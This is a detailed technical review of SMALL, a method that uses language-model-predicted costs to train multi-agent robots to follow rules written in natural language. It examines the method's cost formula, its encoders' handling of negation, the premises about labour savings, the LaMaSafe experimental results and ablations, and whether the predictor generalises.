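For the two robots, take γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.78, which Wang and colleagues list among the preprint's settings, and invent the rest. Robot A's forecast was 2.0 before the step and is 1.5 after it, so δ_c = 0.8 + 0.95 × 1.5 − 2.0 = 0.225. Robot B's forecast went from 0.5 to 0.4, so δ_c = 0 + 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.12. If the team's reward was 0.15 better than expected, then the combined scores are

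robot A: 0.15 − 0.78 × 0.225 ≈ −0.03

robot B: 0.15 − 0.78 × (−0.12) ≈ 0.24.

Training makes A's action slightly less likely in that situation and B's more likely.

If the judge had wrongly answered no for robot A, its δ_c would have been 1.425 − 2.0 = −0.575 and its combined score about 0.60. Driving into the zone would have been rated the better of the two moves, because a cost was forecast and none was recorded. After many such misses, the forecast would drop towards zero and this bonus would fade. The reward would then be the robot's only reason to avoid the zone.

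The multiplier λ should eventually correct a team that violates its rule too often, but slowly, because the preprint sets the step size for λ to 0.00001. With the plain update described earlier, a predicted cost of 20 above the budget raises λ by 0.0002, so going from 0.78 to 0.98 takes a thousand such updates. (The table of settings doesn't give the budget.) For much of the training, λ may therefore act almost like a fixed penalty, which makes it more important whether a typical violation scores 0.8 or 0.5.

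### Why similarity needs a verdict

The preprint lists 83 rules for the grid world, all of which allow lava and grass and forbid water, for example "Lava and grass are fine, but avoid water at all costs." When an agent stands on lava, the description it gets and the rule both mention lava. A similarity score can detect that the two texts share a topic, but it doesn't indicate whether the rule forbids or allows lava. The condensed rule may help if it drops the part about lava, but it could also keep that part, since permission to walk on lava is part of what the user said.

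Research suggests that embedding models commonly handle negation poorly. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the original, and the ninth placed both equally close. One model gave a similarity of 0.96 for the negation and 0.88 for the paraphrase. The problem was less common in a larger collection of sentence pairs, where the original was no closer to its partner than to its negation in about 23% of the pairs that people had rated as very similar in meaning. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating one of two long, almost identical sentences about grant funding raised their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98.

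None of these tests used SMALL's encoder, which might behave differently because of its fine-tuning. But the example triplet gives little reason to expect this. Its third rule is about a different subject, collisions, so the encoder can get the triplet right by topic alone. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an encoder on triplets in which the third text contradicts the first. The similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" then fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the first sentence's similarity to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85.

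An encoder that took full account of negation might distinguish a rule that bans lava from one that allows it, but it could also undermine the rest of the method. SMALL's similarity score seems to work partly because embeddings are insensitive to words like "not". "Stay out of the water" and "The agent is in the water" are opposites in a sense, since the second describes a violation of the first, but SMALL's encoder treats them as similar mainly because they share a topic. If the encoder fully captured negation, the closest match to "Stay out of the water" could be "The agent is staying out of the water", and an agent that obeyed the rule would get the highest score.

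There may be another way to recover the missing information from the embedding. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), which examines models that embed both images and text, finds that adding "not" shifts a text's embedding in a fairly consistent direction. The embedding therefore contains information about the negation that a single similarity score largely loses.

Wang and colleagues instead leave the question to the judge, which receives both full texts and can account for "fine" and "avoid". They say similarity indicates whether a situation is relevant to the rule, and the flag determines whether it breaks the rule. When they removed the flag, the robots became overcautious, committing slightly fewer violations but earning less than half the reward. This would be expected if similarity alone also penalises robots like B that are only near a zone.

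The preprint justifies keeping the similarity score by arguing that language models can recognise a violation but may have trouble stating a numerical cost. The score supplies that number but contributes little to detecting violations. Cao found that even sentence pairs that people considered dissimilar mostly had similarities between 0.2 and 0.8. If SMALL's encoder behaves the same way, the score will hardly ever be zero, and whether a robot gets any cost will depend almost entirely on the judge. If the judge misses a violation, the formula multiplies the similarity by zero, so the robot gets no cost however high the similarity is.

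### The threshold rule

The earlier single-agent method of Lou and colleagues has no judge and relies on its similarity threshold T (0.4 in the grid world, 0.55 in robot navigation). It assigns a cost of 1 to every violation it detects, so rewording a rule cannot change the cost of a detected violation, but it can still change whether the method detects one by moving the similarity across the threshold.

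Fixed thresholds require similarities with a stable meaning, and Lou and colleagues fine-tune their encoder accordingly. For each pair of rules, they minimise

½ (Y − cos(E_1, E_2))²,

where Y is 1 if both rules forbid the same thing and 0 if they don't. This pulls the similarity of matching rules towards 1 and that of other rules towards 0. The triplet loss in SMALL only requires that matching rules be closer than the others by some margin, so it could be satisfied with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 or of 0.6 and 0.0. A threshold of 0.55 would work for both of these cases, but one of 0.7 would miss the match in the second.

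The two robots' invented similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, so a threshold T of 0.55 gives both a cost of 1. Raising T to 0.7 would lower robot B's cost to 0, but it would also miss any real violation whose description scored 0.65. SMALL avoids this trade-off by querying the judge, if the judge is good enough.

Lou and colleagues had tested the judge's question on its own. In a lava-filled grid with a single safe path, they gave a language model the rule and the description, asked whether the agent had broken the rule, and trained the agent on the answers. With GPT-3.5, the agent had the lowest reward and the highest cost of all the variants. GPT-4 detected far more of the violations, and the agent learned a reasonably safe policy, but it still did worse than with the threshold rule. SMALL relies on the same kind of question but uses a much smaller, though newer, model. Neither edition of the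 paper reports how often the judge's answers are correct.

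## The argument that predicted costs widen the use of safe learning

A cost that depends on a small language model's yes-or-no answers will probably be less accurate than a line of code that compares two positions. Researchers who use such a cost anyway expect that more people will be able to use safe learning, and for more kinds of rules. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Many rules that matter exist only in words.
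2. Turning each one into a cost function takes expertise, and somebody has to do it again when the rules change.
3. The people who hold the rules can state them in words.
4. A predictor can turn those words into a good enough training signal.

If all four premises hold, people who can't write cost functions could use safe multi-agent learning, including for tasks where nobody has written one. Only experiments can settle premise 4. The other three are about people and their work, so examining them doesn't require training robots.

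### Rules that exist only in words

Wang and colleagues' main example is driving. Rules such as "keep left unless overtaking" and "yield to vehicles merging from the right" depend on context, may be worded differently in different jurisdictions, and can change over time. For the highway task in their 2026 edition, they took four rules (264, 265, 267 and 268) from the Highway Code, the UK's official guide for road users. Five learning cars have to follow these rules on a multi-lane road shared with five cars that don't learn.

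Some hazards are also easier to describe than to measure. *VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle approaching a stopped school bus that has its STOP sign out while children cross the road. A human driver would brake, although nothing has gone wrong yet. A cost function that only registers collisions would return zero, and one that covered every such scene would need a very long list of visual cues.

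But a rule that people have only written in words may still be fairly easy to code. The highway simulator adds a cost of 1 when a car breaks one of the four rules and 5 when it crashes, so somebody must have programmed a test for each rule. Wang and colleagues use these costs only to evaluate the cars, but they could also have used them for training.

Other constraints start out as numbers. An engineer who knows a motor's highest safe speed gains nothing by writing it as a sentence for a language model to interpret. Premise 1 is therefore true of many rules, but some of them lack a cost function only because nobody has programmed one yet.

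### The work of writing a cost function

Yang and colleagues illustrate the second premise by comparing the sentence "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water" with its mathematical form, which is roughly

Σ_t I(lava at step t) × I(no water before step t) = 0.

Here I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the agent's steps on lava before it first reaches water. Most people who could say the sentence couldn't write the formula, though a programmer could write it in a few lines of code, with a variable that records whether the agent has reached water.

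The rule "keep left unless overtaking" is harder to write as a cost. The cost should be 1 when a car is outside the leftmost lane without overtaking. Even if the simulator provides each car's lane, position and speed, the programmer has to decide what counts as overtaking. The programmer might require a slower car within 50 metres in the lane to the left, or require that the car has passed one in the last three seconds. Both numbers are judgement calls, and a traffic expert might object to either.

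With SMALL, the judging model sets this threshold instead, separately for each description, and nobody can look up the distance it uses. A description of a single moment may also omit whether the car has just passed another car.

Lou and colleagues give a different example, a navigation task in which the agent should keep away from anything that could damage it. The designer of the cost function must know all the harmful objects in advance, because the function assigns no cost to hitting an object missing from the list. A sentence such as "Stay away from anything that could damage you" also covers objects that nobody thought of, which is an advantage of stating the constraint in words.

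This advantage reaches the agent only if the descriptor mentions the object. Lou and colleagues' descriptor fills in predefined templates, so an object without a template may never appear in the text. Somebody still has to list the objects in advance, although they no longer need to know which are harmful. (In the paper's own robot task, each rule bans one of four hazard types, and the designers knew all four.)

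Another part of premise 2 is that the work has to be repeated when rules change. Wang and colleagues write that this happens when the constraints evolve "or when their verbal phrasing changes", but new phrasing alone requires no new code. The preprint's 83 grid-world rules all ban water and collisions in different words, and one pair of cost functions covers them all. A change in meaning does require new code, though sometimes only a number has to change.

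Retraining may be a bigger burden than recoding. Yang and colleagues point out that a policy trained under fixed constraints doesn't transfer easily to new tasks. A policy that takes the rule's embedding as input, as in SMALL, might follow a new rule without further training if it generalises. But this doesn't require predicted costs. Lou and colleagues gave their baseline algorithms the same embeddings along with ground-truth costs, so those policies could also respond to a rule's text.

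Language models can also reduce the need for expertise by writing the cost function. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* for single agents that learn from recorded data with few or no violations. They give a language model a description of the task, the meaning of the state variables, the rule in ordinary language, and an instruction to be stricter than the rule. The model returns a cost function as code.

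The researchers then test the code on their data. The code must flag every example in a small set of known violations, if they have one, and the share of safe examples it flags must fall within a range they chose. If the code fails, the model receives feedback and tries again. If no version passes before the queries run out, the researchers use the one that came closest.

This weakens premise 2 considerably. Somebody who can't program could state a rule once and get a function that an engineer can read and test. Running that function at every step requires no further queries, whereas SMALL needs 2,000 per episode for two robots. The method still needs people who know what each number in the robot's observation means and can supply data for the test. It also can't help if the rule concerns something no variable records, such as whether a floor is wet.

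### Whether people can state their rules

Yang and colleagues collected their written rules from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. This is weaker evidence for premise 3 than it might seem, because the workers worded the rules but did not come up with them. Each worker received a picture and description of the environment, the thing to avoid, and one further detail, such as the number of visits allowed or the minimum safe distance. The researchers then filtered the workers' texts with a keyword script and checked them by hand.

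The result was 984 texts for the grid world and 2,381 for the robot tasks, so people can phrase a given rule in many ways. It's less clear whether they can state a rule they know only from experience, because these workers started from a complete specification. The cleaning probably also removed some of the unclear or incomplete rules that would have tested the premise.

An experienced cleaner might recognise a floor that robots should avoid without being able to explain how. In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) start from a similar concern, that safe learning often assumes people know the constraints perfectly in advance. They propose learning constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour. In a text game, picking up a key could be a good example and drinking poison a bad one.

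The idea was tested only as a proof of concept, in a text-based navigation task. With physical robots, someone would have to record or stage the bad examples, which may be reasonable for wet floors but much less so for collisions with people. Still, the cleaner could sort recordings into good and bad without having to state a rule.

Even a clear rule such as "Stay off wet floors" doesn't specify how much violation is acceptable, so in SMALL the user also sets the budget d. Because this budget isn't a count of violations, an office manager would probably need an engineer's help to set it.

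### The specification hidden in the descriptor

The strongest objection to the argument is that SMALL moves the work of specification to a different place. The descriptor in the preprint's grid world shows this most clearly. A programmed cost for the rule about water would be

*if the tile under the agent is water, return 1; otherwise return 0.*

The part of the hand-written descriptor that handles hazards is essentially

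*if the tile under the agent is lava, water or grass, print "Agent is on a [hazard type] tile. Hazard detected!"*

Both programs make the same check, and whoever wrote the descriptor also had to decide which tiles count as hazards. The language models only have to work out which hazard the rule forbids.

Working out what a rule bans takes some understanding of language, especially when the rule is a riddle, but it needs to happen only once per rule. This world has only seven possible bans: lava, water, grass, any two of them, or all three. A language model could read the rule at the start of an episode and select one of seven ready-made cost functions, whose code would then compute the costs exactly. This would take one query per episode instead of up to 600 for two agents over 300 steps.

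Rules in the robot task can involve distances and directions as well as types of object, so there are many more possible rules than anyone could list in advance. This makes the argument for a predictor stronger there. But the judge still receives only the facts that the descriptor includes, and a rule can be impossible to enforce if the descriptor leaves out a fact it depends on.

All 83 grid rules in the Wang and colleagues preprint prohibit collisions between agents, but none of the descriptor's four templates mentions another agent. If two agents collide on a safe tile, the templates give each the text "Agent is on a safe tile. No hazards detected." Even a perfect judge couldn't detect the collision from that text. A programmer writing a cost function for collisions would have noticed at once that it needed both agents' positions.

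People make other choices that affect the predicted cost. They write the prompt that condenses the rule, with a few worked examples, and they choose the rules for fine-tuning the encoder and, in Lou and colleagues' method, the similarity threshold. These choices don't require a formula for the rule, but they do require someone who understands both the environment and the language models, which is arguably rarer than the ability to write a cost function.

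### Counting the work

Defenders of SMALL can fairly reply that one descriptor can serve many rules. Once an engineer has written it, a user can ban water and later ban lava without new code. Most of the engineering work is then done once per environment instead of once for each rule.

Suppose it takes c hours to write and test one cost function, D hours to build the descriptor and its prompts for one environment, and w hours to word and try out one rule. With E environments and R different rules in each, the total work is

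programmed costs: E × R × c

SMALL: E × (D + R × w).

SMALL saves work if R × c is greater than D + R × w. As long as c is greater than w, this means

R > D / (c − w).

The number of environments cancels out, so only the number of rules per environment matters. With invented values of c = 2, D = 20 and w = 0.25, the break-even point is 20 / 1.75 ≈ 11.4 rules, so SMALL saves work when each environment has at least 12 rules.

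| Case | Programmed costs | SMALL |
|---|---|---|
| One environment with 50 rules | 100 hours | 32.5 hours |
| One environment with 4 rules | 8 hours | 21 hours |
| Ten environments with 1 rule each | 20 hours | 202.5 hours |

An "environment" here means anything that a single descriptor can cover. If a manufacturer puts the same model of robot in 200 similar offices, one descriptor may be enough for all of them. If each office has three house rules and no two rules are the same, programming all 600 would take 1,200 hours, compared with 170 for SMALL. The manufacturer's engineers would be needed for only the first 20 of those 170 hours, and the office managers would do the rest. In cases like this, predicted costs could make safe learning available to many more people.

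The engineer has to extend the descriptor when a manager's rule depends on something it doesn't report. For example, the rule "Don't enter a meeting room while people are using it" needs a descriptor that reports whether rooms are occupied. The manager may not realise that the descriptor needs extending, because SMALL accepts any sentence as a rule.

The published experiments are closer to the unfavourable cases in the table. The preprint's grid world has one ban on terrain and one on collisions, its robot task has one on blue circles and one on collisions, and the later highway task has four traffic rules. These experiments were designed to test whether the method works, so having few rules is not a flaw, but they don't show that the method saves labour.

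The values of c and w matter as much as the number of rules. If a language model writes the cost functions and c falls to half an hour, SMALL needs more than 80 rules to save work, not counting the time spent explaining the state variables to the model. If users have to set a new budget for each rule, w rises. If they also want to check each new rule with a programmed count of true violations, w includes c and SMALL can never save work. Labelling a sample of recorded runs by hand might take less work, but it also adds to w.

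### Replacing the descriptor with learned perception

Wang and colleagues propose replacing their descriptor with a learned model that would convert images, states or whole trajectories directly into representations that can be compared with text. This could reduce the 20 hours in the example and let the robots respond to objects for which nobody had written a template.

Some recent methods for single vehicles need less hand-written input. Qu and colleagues feed the picture from a car's front camera and the car's speed to a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. The model returns a safety score between 0 and 1. It scores recorded driving data in advance, and a second model learns to predict the scores, so the vision-language model isn't queried while the policy trains. The method needs no hand-written descriptor, but people wrote the prompt and a risk scale from "ideal"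 to "critical". The score describes how safe the scene looks in general, not whether the car has broken a particular written rule. The method also keeps a separate cost function.

Tetteh and Fleming wrote different captions for each environment in their method that uses image similarities alongside the true cost. In a later paper, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026), they examined what such a similarity score measures. They used CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common embedding space, to compare pictures from a simulated car race with four captions describing safe driving and four describing danger. The score was based on the difference between a picture's average similarities to the two groups. They computed it for recorded runs of policies that had never received it, so it couldn't have influenced the driving.

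The score began to fall about 20 steps before a collision, as expected of a hazard detector. But in runs from three of the policies, it fell by 1.37 standard deviations when obstacles were far away and by only 0.34 when they were near. The smaller drop could have been due to chance. Negating the four safe captions made almost no difference. With captions about unrelated scenes, the score rose rather than fell before a collision.

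Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly measures how closely a picture resembles a racing car on a track, the scene that all eight captions share. A car that has drifted off course no longer matches this scene and is also more likely to crash. The result also depended on the camera: in the race, only the view from the car showed a clear drop before collisions, while in one of the other tasks only the overhead views did.

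Here too, someone still has to specify the cost, now through the captions and the camera. Writing eight captions is much less work than programming a descriptor, but it's harder to tell from them what the resulting cost will respond to. Anyone who reads the grid world's four template sentences can see that collisions are missing. Tetteh and Fleming needed 130 collisions, which they identified from the simulator's ground-truth cost, to find out what the captions measured.

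## What the experiments measured and found

Wang and colleagues also used a simulator's true counts to test SMALL. They built LaMaSafe, a set of three simulated environments in which agents train under a written rule. The evidence that predicted costs are a good enough training signal for teams of agents comes mostly from these counts.

### The three LaMaSafe environments

| Environment | Agents and episode | Stated reward | What adds to the true cost |
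|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Two agents, up to 300 steps | Up to 3 for an agent that finds its own ball, less if it takes longer | 1 for entering terrain that the rule forbids, 1 for a collision |
| Goal | Two robots in most tests, 1,000 steps | Minus the distance to the target at each step | 1 for contact with a blue hazard or, under some rules, a green vase; 1 for coming within one metre of another robot |
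| Highway | Five learning cars and five others, 50 steps | For each car and step, 0.2 for not crashing and up to 0.8 for speed | 5 for a crash, 1 for breaking the traffic rule |

In the grid world, an agent that finds its ball at step t earns

3 × max(0.1, 1 − t/300),

which is 2.4 at step 60 and 0.3 at step 290. Two agents can therefore earn at most 6. One layout, Random, scatters lava, water and grass over the grid. The other, One-Path, fills the grid with lava except for a single winding path.

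Wang and colleagues point out in the preprint that One-Path is difficult only if the rule bans lava, but all 83 grid rules listed there allow it. Under those rules, the agents could walk anywhere and break a rule only by colliding. SMALL's descriptor doesn't cover collisions, so SMALL would have had nothing to learn from on this layout, yet the reported violations fell sharply. Perhaps the experiments also used rules against lava that are missing from the list.

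The robot task can use a simple Point robot, a Car or a four-legged Ant. Its Easy, Medium and Hard levels contain increasing numbers of hazards and vases. The stated reward cannot have produced the reported results. It is minus a robot's distance to its target, so it can never exceed zero, and two robots that stayed a metre from their targets would collect −2,000 in an episode. The totals in Wang and colleagues' tables are all positive, between 5.1 and 13.9.

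A very similar public task, Safety-Gymnasium's *MultiGoal*, suggests an explanation. There the reward at each step is

(previous distance − current distance) × β,

where β is a scaling factor, plus a bonus whenever a robot reaches its target. A robot that starts two metres away and arrives earns 2β and the bonus. If LaMaSafe uses a similar formula, a total of 12 would largely reflect how many targets the robots reached. Nobody can convert it into a number of targets without knowing β and the bonus, so it is hard to say what a loss of one point means in practice.

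The preprint's main text describes a violation count for this task that leaves out collisions between robots. Wang and colleagues list a cost for collisions in the 2026 edition, but their table of ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) repeats the preprint's figures. So either the preprint's main text describes the count wrongly, or the 2026 table also leaves out collisions between robots.

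On the highway, a car's speed reward rises evenly from 0 at 20 m/s to 0.8 at 30 m/s. Five cars that never crash and always drive at top speed would earn 5 × 50 × 1 = 250. Crashes don't end the episode. Wang and colleagues assign a crash a cost of 5 in their description of the environment, but write in their description of the metrics that each violation adds a "unit penalty". A cost of 20 might therefore mean 20 breaches of the traffic rule, four crashes, or a mixture. If a crash does count as 5, the cost recorded under a given traffic rule could fall a lot because the cars crash less, even if they follow the rule no better.

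### Results against agents that ignore the rule

Wang and colleagues compared SMALL-MAPPO and SMALL-HAPPO with plain MAPPO and HAPPO, training each three times with different random seeds. In the grid world, the SMALL versions had far fewer violations on both layouts, and rewards differed by no more than the error bars. In the robot task, they again had far fewer violations, and their rewards were competitive, especially at the Medium and Hard levels. On the highway, they had lower costs under all four rules, especially rules 264 and 267, but their rewards were about 10–15% lower in some cases.

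That loss may be smaller than it sounds. A car that never crashes and drives at 27.5 m/s earns 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 per step. Slowing to 26.5 m/s reduces this by 10%, and slowing to 26 m/s reduces it by 15%. Many road users would accept that slowdown in exchange for fewer crashes and broken rules.

None of the methods eliminated violations. In 2024, Wang and colleagues wrote that SMALL converges to "extremely low cost in almost all environments", but in the later edition they note that costs are not driven to zero and that the safety they found is "empirical rather than guaranteed".

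The comparison with MAPPO and HAPPO is less demanding than it looks. Both receive the embedding of the rule as an extra input, which Wang and colleagues say makes the comparison fair, but their training includes no cost, so they can't learn that the embedding describes something to avoid. If the shortest way to a target leads through a blue zone, robots trained with them will take it. Almost any cost that rises near hazards would probably beat them on safety, even a crude one that penalises a robot whenever its description mentions something blue.

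The comparison does show that SMALL's costs generally steer agents toward breaking fewer rules while still letting them do their task. Task performance matters because a robot could also break few rules by never moving.

### The Ant task in numbers

Wang and colleagues give exact figures for one setting, two Ants at the Easy level. The "gap" columns show how many standard errors each variant is from the full method, SMALL-HAPPO. The gaps are calculated on the assumption that "±", which neither edition defines, is the standard deviation over three runs.

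| Variant | Reward | Gap | True cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMALL-HAPPO | 11.6 ± 2.1 | – | 5.8 ± 4.2 | – |
| HAPPO | 12.5 ± 2.4 | 0.5 | 22.4 ± 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Random vector in place of the rule's embedding | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 1.2 | 34.5 ± 5.8 | 6.9 |
| No fine-tuning of the encoder | 6.3 ± 3.4 | 2.3 | 10.5 ± 3.9 | 1.4 |
| No judging model | 12.5 ± 2.5 | 0.5 | 10.8 ± 3.7 | 1.5 |
| No descriptor | 7.9 ± 3.1 | 1.7 | 9.6 ± 4.0 | 1.1 |
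| No violation flag in the cost formula | 5.1 ± 1.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 ± 1.1 | 0.4 |

The costs of HAPPO and SMALL-HAPPO, for example, differ by 16.6, with a standard error of √(4.0²/3 + 4.2²/3) ≈ 3.3. The difference is therefore about five standard errors. With three runs on each side, chance would produce a gap of more than 2.8 standard errors only about one time in twenty.

SMALL's main result, a reduction in violations of about 74%, easily passes this test. Even if "±" already means the standard error, the gap is still 2.9 standard errors.

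The evidence that this reduced the robots' reward only slightly is weaker. They earned 0.9 points less on average, but three runs per method are too few to measure such a difference precisely. The figures are compatible with anything from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 6. A loss of 6 points would be nearly half of HAPPO's reward, though the similar pattern in the other environments makes a loss of that size less likely. Still, "comparable reward" here means that nobody detected a difference, and the test could have missed a fairly big one.

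It is also unclear what the figure of 5.8 violations counts. Wang and colleagues say in an appendix to the preprint that costs add up at every time step a violation lasts. They give the size of the floor as 4 by 4, without a unit. If the unit is metres, the forbidden zone of a single hazard, a circle with a radius of one metre, covers a fifth of the floor. Robots that ignored the rule would then probably spend hundreds of steps in such zones, yet HAPPO's two Ants recorded only 22.4 violations in total. Each entry into a zone may count once, however long the robot stays, or the zones may be smaller than described. If each entry counts once, six violations could mean far more than six time steps inside the zones.

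Nor do the figures show whether the robots stayed within their budget, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

### Replacing the rule with random numbers

To test whether SMALL succeeds because it understands the rule, Wang and colleagues replaced the rule's embedding with a random vector of the same length. Violations rose to 34.5, above even HAPPO's 22.4. They conclude that the improvement comes from understanding language, not merely from having extra inputs. They suggest that the reward was higher, at 13.9, because the random inputs encouraged the robots to explore, but the gap is only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

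The test changes both the policy's input and the cost formula, because the embedding is used in both. Two unrelated vectors of 768 numbers, the length of a standard BERT embedding, typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero. If SMALL's score is close to the plain cosine, a violation that would normally receive a cost of 0.7 receives a cost near zero, even when the judging model correctly answers yes. These low costs alone may explain why the robots in this test broke the rule so often.

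The experiment therefore confirms that the method depends on the predicted costs. It doesn't show whether the robots use the rule's embedding to decide what to avoid. Testing that would require replacing the embedding given to the policy with a random vector, while still computing the costs from the real rule. The robots might do just as well in this task with the random vector, because the listed rules all forbid the same two things.

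### Removing one component at a time

Removing the flag v has the clearest effect of the four ablations. Similarity alone then determines the cost, and the robots become overcautious. Their reward falls by 4.4 standard errors, while the small drop in violations could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues describe another, confusingly similar ablation as removing the judging model and relying only on the encoder. That should also leave similarity as the whole cost, yet these robots earned a reward of 12.5 with 10.8 violations, both more than twice the figures for the robots without the flag. Two experiments that did the same thing could not plausibly differ that much in reward.

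In the preprint, Wang and colleagues label the same row "w/o Decoder". The decoder is the kind of language model that both condenses the rule and judges violations, so removing it altogether would mean comparing each description with the rule in its original wording, including riddles. If the resulting similarities were too low or too uniform to guide the robots, that would explain why they behaved more like HAPPO. On this interpretation, the row measures the value of condensing the rule at least as much as the value of the judge. The 2026 edition reports the same figures but attributes the effect to the judge alone.

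Without fine-tuning, the robots earned about half as much reward and had nearly twice as many violations. The judging model works on text, not embeddings, so fine-tuning the encoder can't change which violations it flags. It can only change the cost assigned to each flagged violation and the input the policy receives. If the result is real, it suggests that the size of the costs matters a great deal. But the gaps are only 1.4 standard errors for violations and 2.3 for reward, too small to be statistically significant with three runs.

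The same caution applies to the descriptor. When Wang and colleagues encoded the full textual observations instead of the short lists of nearby obstacles, the reward fell to 7.9 and violations rose to 9.6. Both changes are in the expected direction, but neither is large compared with the spread between runs. Several ablations point the same way, which is some evidence that each component helps. With ten runs per variant instead of three, and the same spreads, the gaps would be about 1.8 times as large relative to their standard errors, which would probably be enough to answer several of these questions.

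### How accurate the predictor is

All these figures describe the robots' behaviour, which depends on the predictor but also on the learning algorithm, the multiplier and the length of training. To assess the predictor itself, one compares its output with the true cost at each step. Recall is the share of real violations that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real violations. The F1 score combines them as

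F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Lou and colleagues made this comparison for their single-agent threshold method. On a grid with scattered hazards, they found:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder without fine-tuning | 87.4% | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| Encoder with fine-tuning | 89.8% | 98.0% | 93.7% |

For every 100 real violations, the predictor missed about 13 before fine-tuning and 2 afterwards, and raised 11 or 12 false alarms both times. Fine-tuning took only ten rounds, each with 128 pairs of rules. This is the best evidence in these papers that language models can turn a rule into accurate costs, but it comes from one layout of one grid world, where the descriptor had exact information about every tile.

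The accuracy of cost predictions also affected the agents' behavior. When Lou and colleagues stopped condensing the rules, the predictions became much less accurate and violations on a lava-filled layout rose from 3.2 to 6.8 per episode, while reward stayed about the same.

In another test, they replaced BERT with an LSTM, an older type of network with no general knowledge of language, and gave it the same fine-tuning. It predicted costs so poorly that training collapsed. But when the agent received true costs instead, it performed well using the LSTM's encoding of the rule. A policy can apparently learn what a rule's encoding means if the costs are correct, even when the encoding is useless for predicting them. This makes errors in the cost predictor more serious than errors in the encoding the policy receives.

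Neither edition of the SMALL paper reports precision, recall or any other direct measure of the predictor's accuracy. Lou and colleagues' 98% doesn't apply to SMALL, which relies on a judging model instead of a threshold. A closer comparison is the test described earlier, in which Lou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the judge's question. Even GPT-4's answers produced worse agents than the threshold did. SMALL's judges are different models and answer about different descriptions, so they could do better or worse.

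The missing figures would help to explain the 5.8 violations that remained in the Ant task. If SMALL's recall was 98%, the predictor flagged nearly all of them and the robots committed them anyway, so a higher multiplier or longer training might help. If recall was 50%, the predictor missed half of the violations, and more training on the same signal could make the robots better at committing the ones it missed. Wang and colleagues could have distinguished these cases by running the predictor on their test episodes, since they already had the true counts.

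### Agents trained on true costs

The most useful comparison for someone choosing a method is between two teams that use the same algorithm, one trained on predicted costs and the other on true ones, because it shows how doing without a programmed cost affects performance. For the preprint, Wang and colleagues ran such a comparison between SMALL and two methods with access to true costs, MAPPO-Lagrange and HAPPO-Lagrange, on the Hard level of the Ant task with four robots. They report that SMALL mostly performed similarly or slightly worse, and occasionally better.

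This is a more impressive result than beating plain MAPPO, because the competitors were trained to obey the same rules and had exact information about violations. But it covers only one kind of robot at one level of difficulty, and the 2026 edition omits it. Wang and colleagues state in that edition that all the algorithms they tested, including the baselines, use only information derived from language. The 2026 edition also adds a highway environment, but doesn't show how well cars trained on the true costs would have done there.

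Single-agent research has more of these comparisons. Lou and colleagues trained agents on 20 written rules per task, with four random seeds. They compared their method with PPO-Lagrangian, which takes the same Lagrangian approach but uses true costs. In the robot tasks, they also compared it with CPO (constrained policy optimisation), another standard safe algorithm. The agents trained on predicted costs learned policies about as safe as the others, and safer in some tasks. On the grid with scattered hazards, both Lagrangian methods earned more reward than an agent that ignored the rule. The researchers attribute this to speed, since an episode ends when the agent has found everything, and finishing early both avoids violations and earns more reward.

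Dong and colleagues compared true and predicted costs most systematically, using TTCT, their predictor for rules about whole sequences of events. They trained each of three safe learning algorithms once on true costs and once on predicted costs, in a grid world and a robot task. In every case, the agents trained on predicted costs broke the rules less often, by a factor of up to four, and earned about the same reward.

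Agents trained on TTCT's predicted costs did better than agents trained on the true costs, which is surprising because TTCT learned to imitate those costs. The true cost was 0 at every step before a violation, whereas TTCT also assigns smaller costs to steps that bring a violation closer. When Dong and colleagues removed those smaller costs, the agents did about as well as the ones trained on true costs.

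So the predictor seems to have recognised violations as well as the programmed function did, and the additional safety came from the early warnings. An engineer could also add warnings to a programmed cost, which might have let the agents trained on true costs catch up. In the robot task, two of the three algorithms broke the rules *more* often as training on true costs went on.

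## Whether learned cost predictors generalise

All these results come from tests that resemble the conditions the predictor was built for. A company with three delivery robots and freshly mopped floors would use it with rules and in rooms that no researcher has tested. Four things can change between those tests and the company's use.

| What changes | Example | What has to cope with the change |
|---|---|---|
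| The wording | "Stay off wet floors" becomes "Don't drive where it's still damp" | The language models |
| The rule | A ban on wet floors becomes a ban on carpets | The language models, and the descriptor if it doesn't report carpets yet |
| The situation | A puddle lies half under a doormat | The descriptor and the judging model |
| The environment or the sensors | The robots move to a hospital, or get laser scanners instead of cameras | The descriptor, which somebody may have to rewrite |

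The predictor and the policy can fail separately. If the predictor gives the right costs for a ban on carpets but the policy doesn't follow the ban, the company can retrain the policy on those costs. Retraining on wrong costs would teach the robots the wrong rule.

### Eighty-three ways to ban water

Wang and colleagues claim in their preprint that SMALL understands descriptions "that it has never encountered before". They list their rules in an appendix, so anyone can check how much was new.

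All 83 grid-world rules ban water and collisions. Six repeat an earlier rule word for word, so there are 77 different texts, which combine about forty sentences on terrain with thirteen warnings about other robots. Every rule contains the word "water" except one, which has "you cannot swim" instead.

A predictor that ignored the text and always assigned a cost to water would be right about terrain under all 83 rules, so good results on this list can't show that SMALL would follow a different rule. They do give some evidence about how it handles wording. Each rule names two permitted terrains as well as the forbidden one, so a predictor that flagged every terrain mentioned would often be wrong. The rules also vary in sentence structure, with examples such as "Stay away from water, even if you can handle lava and grass."

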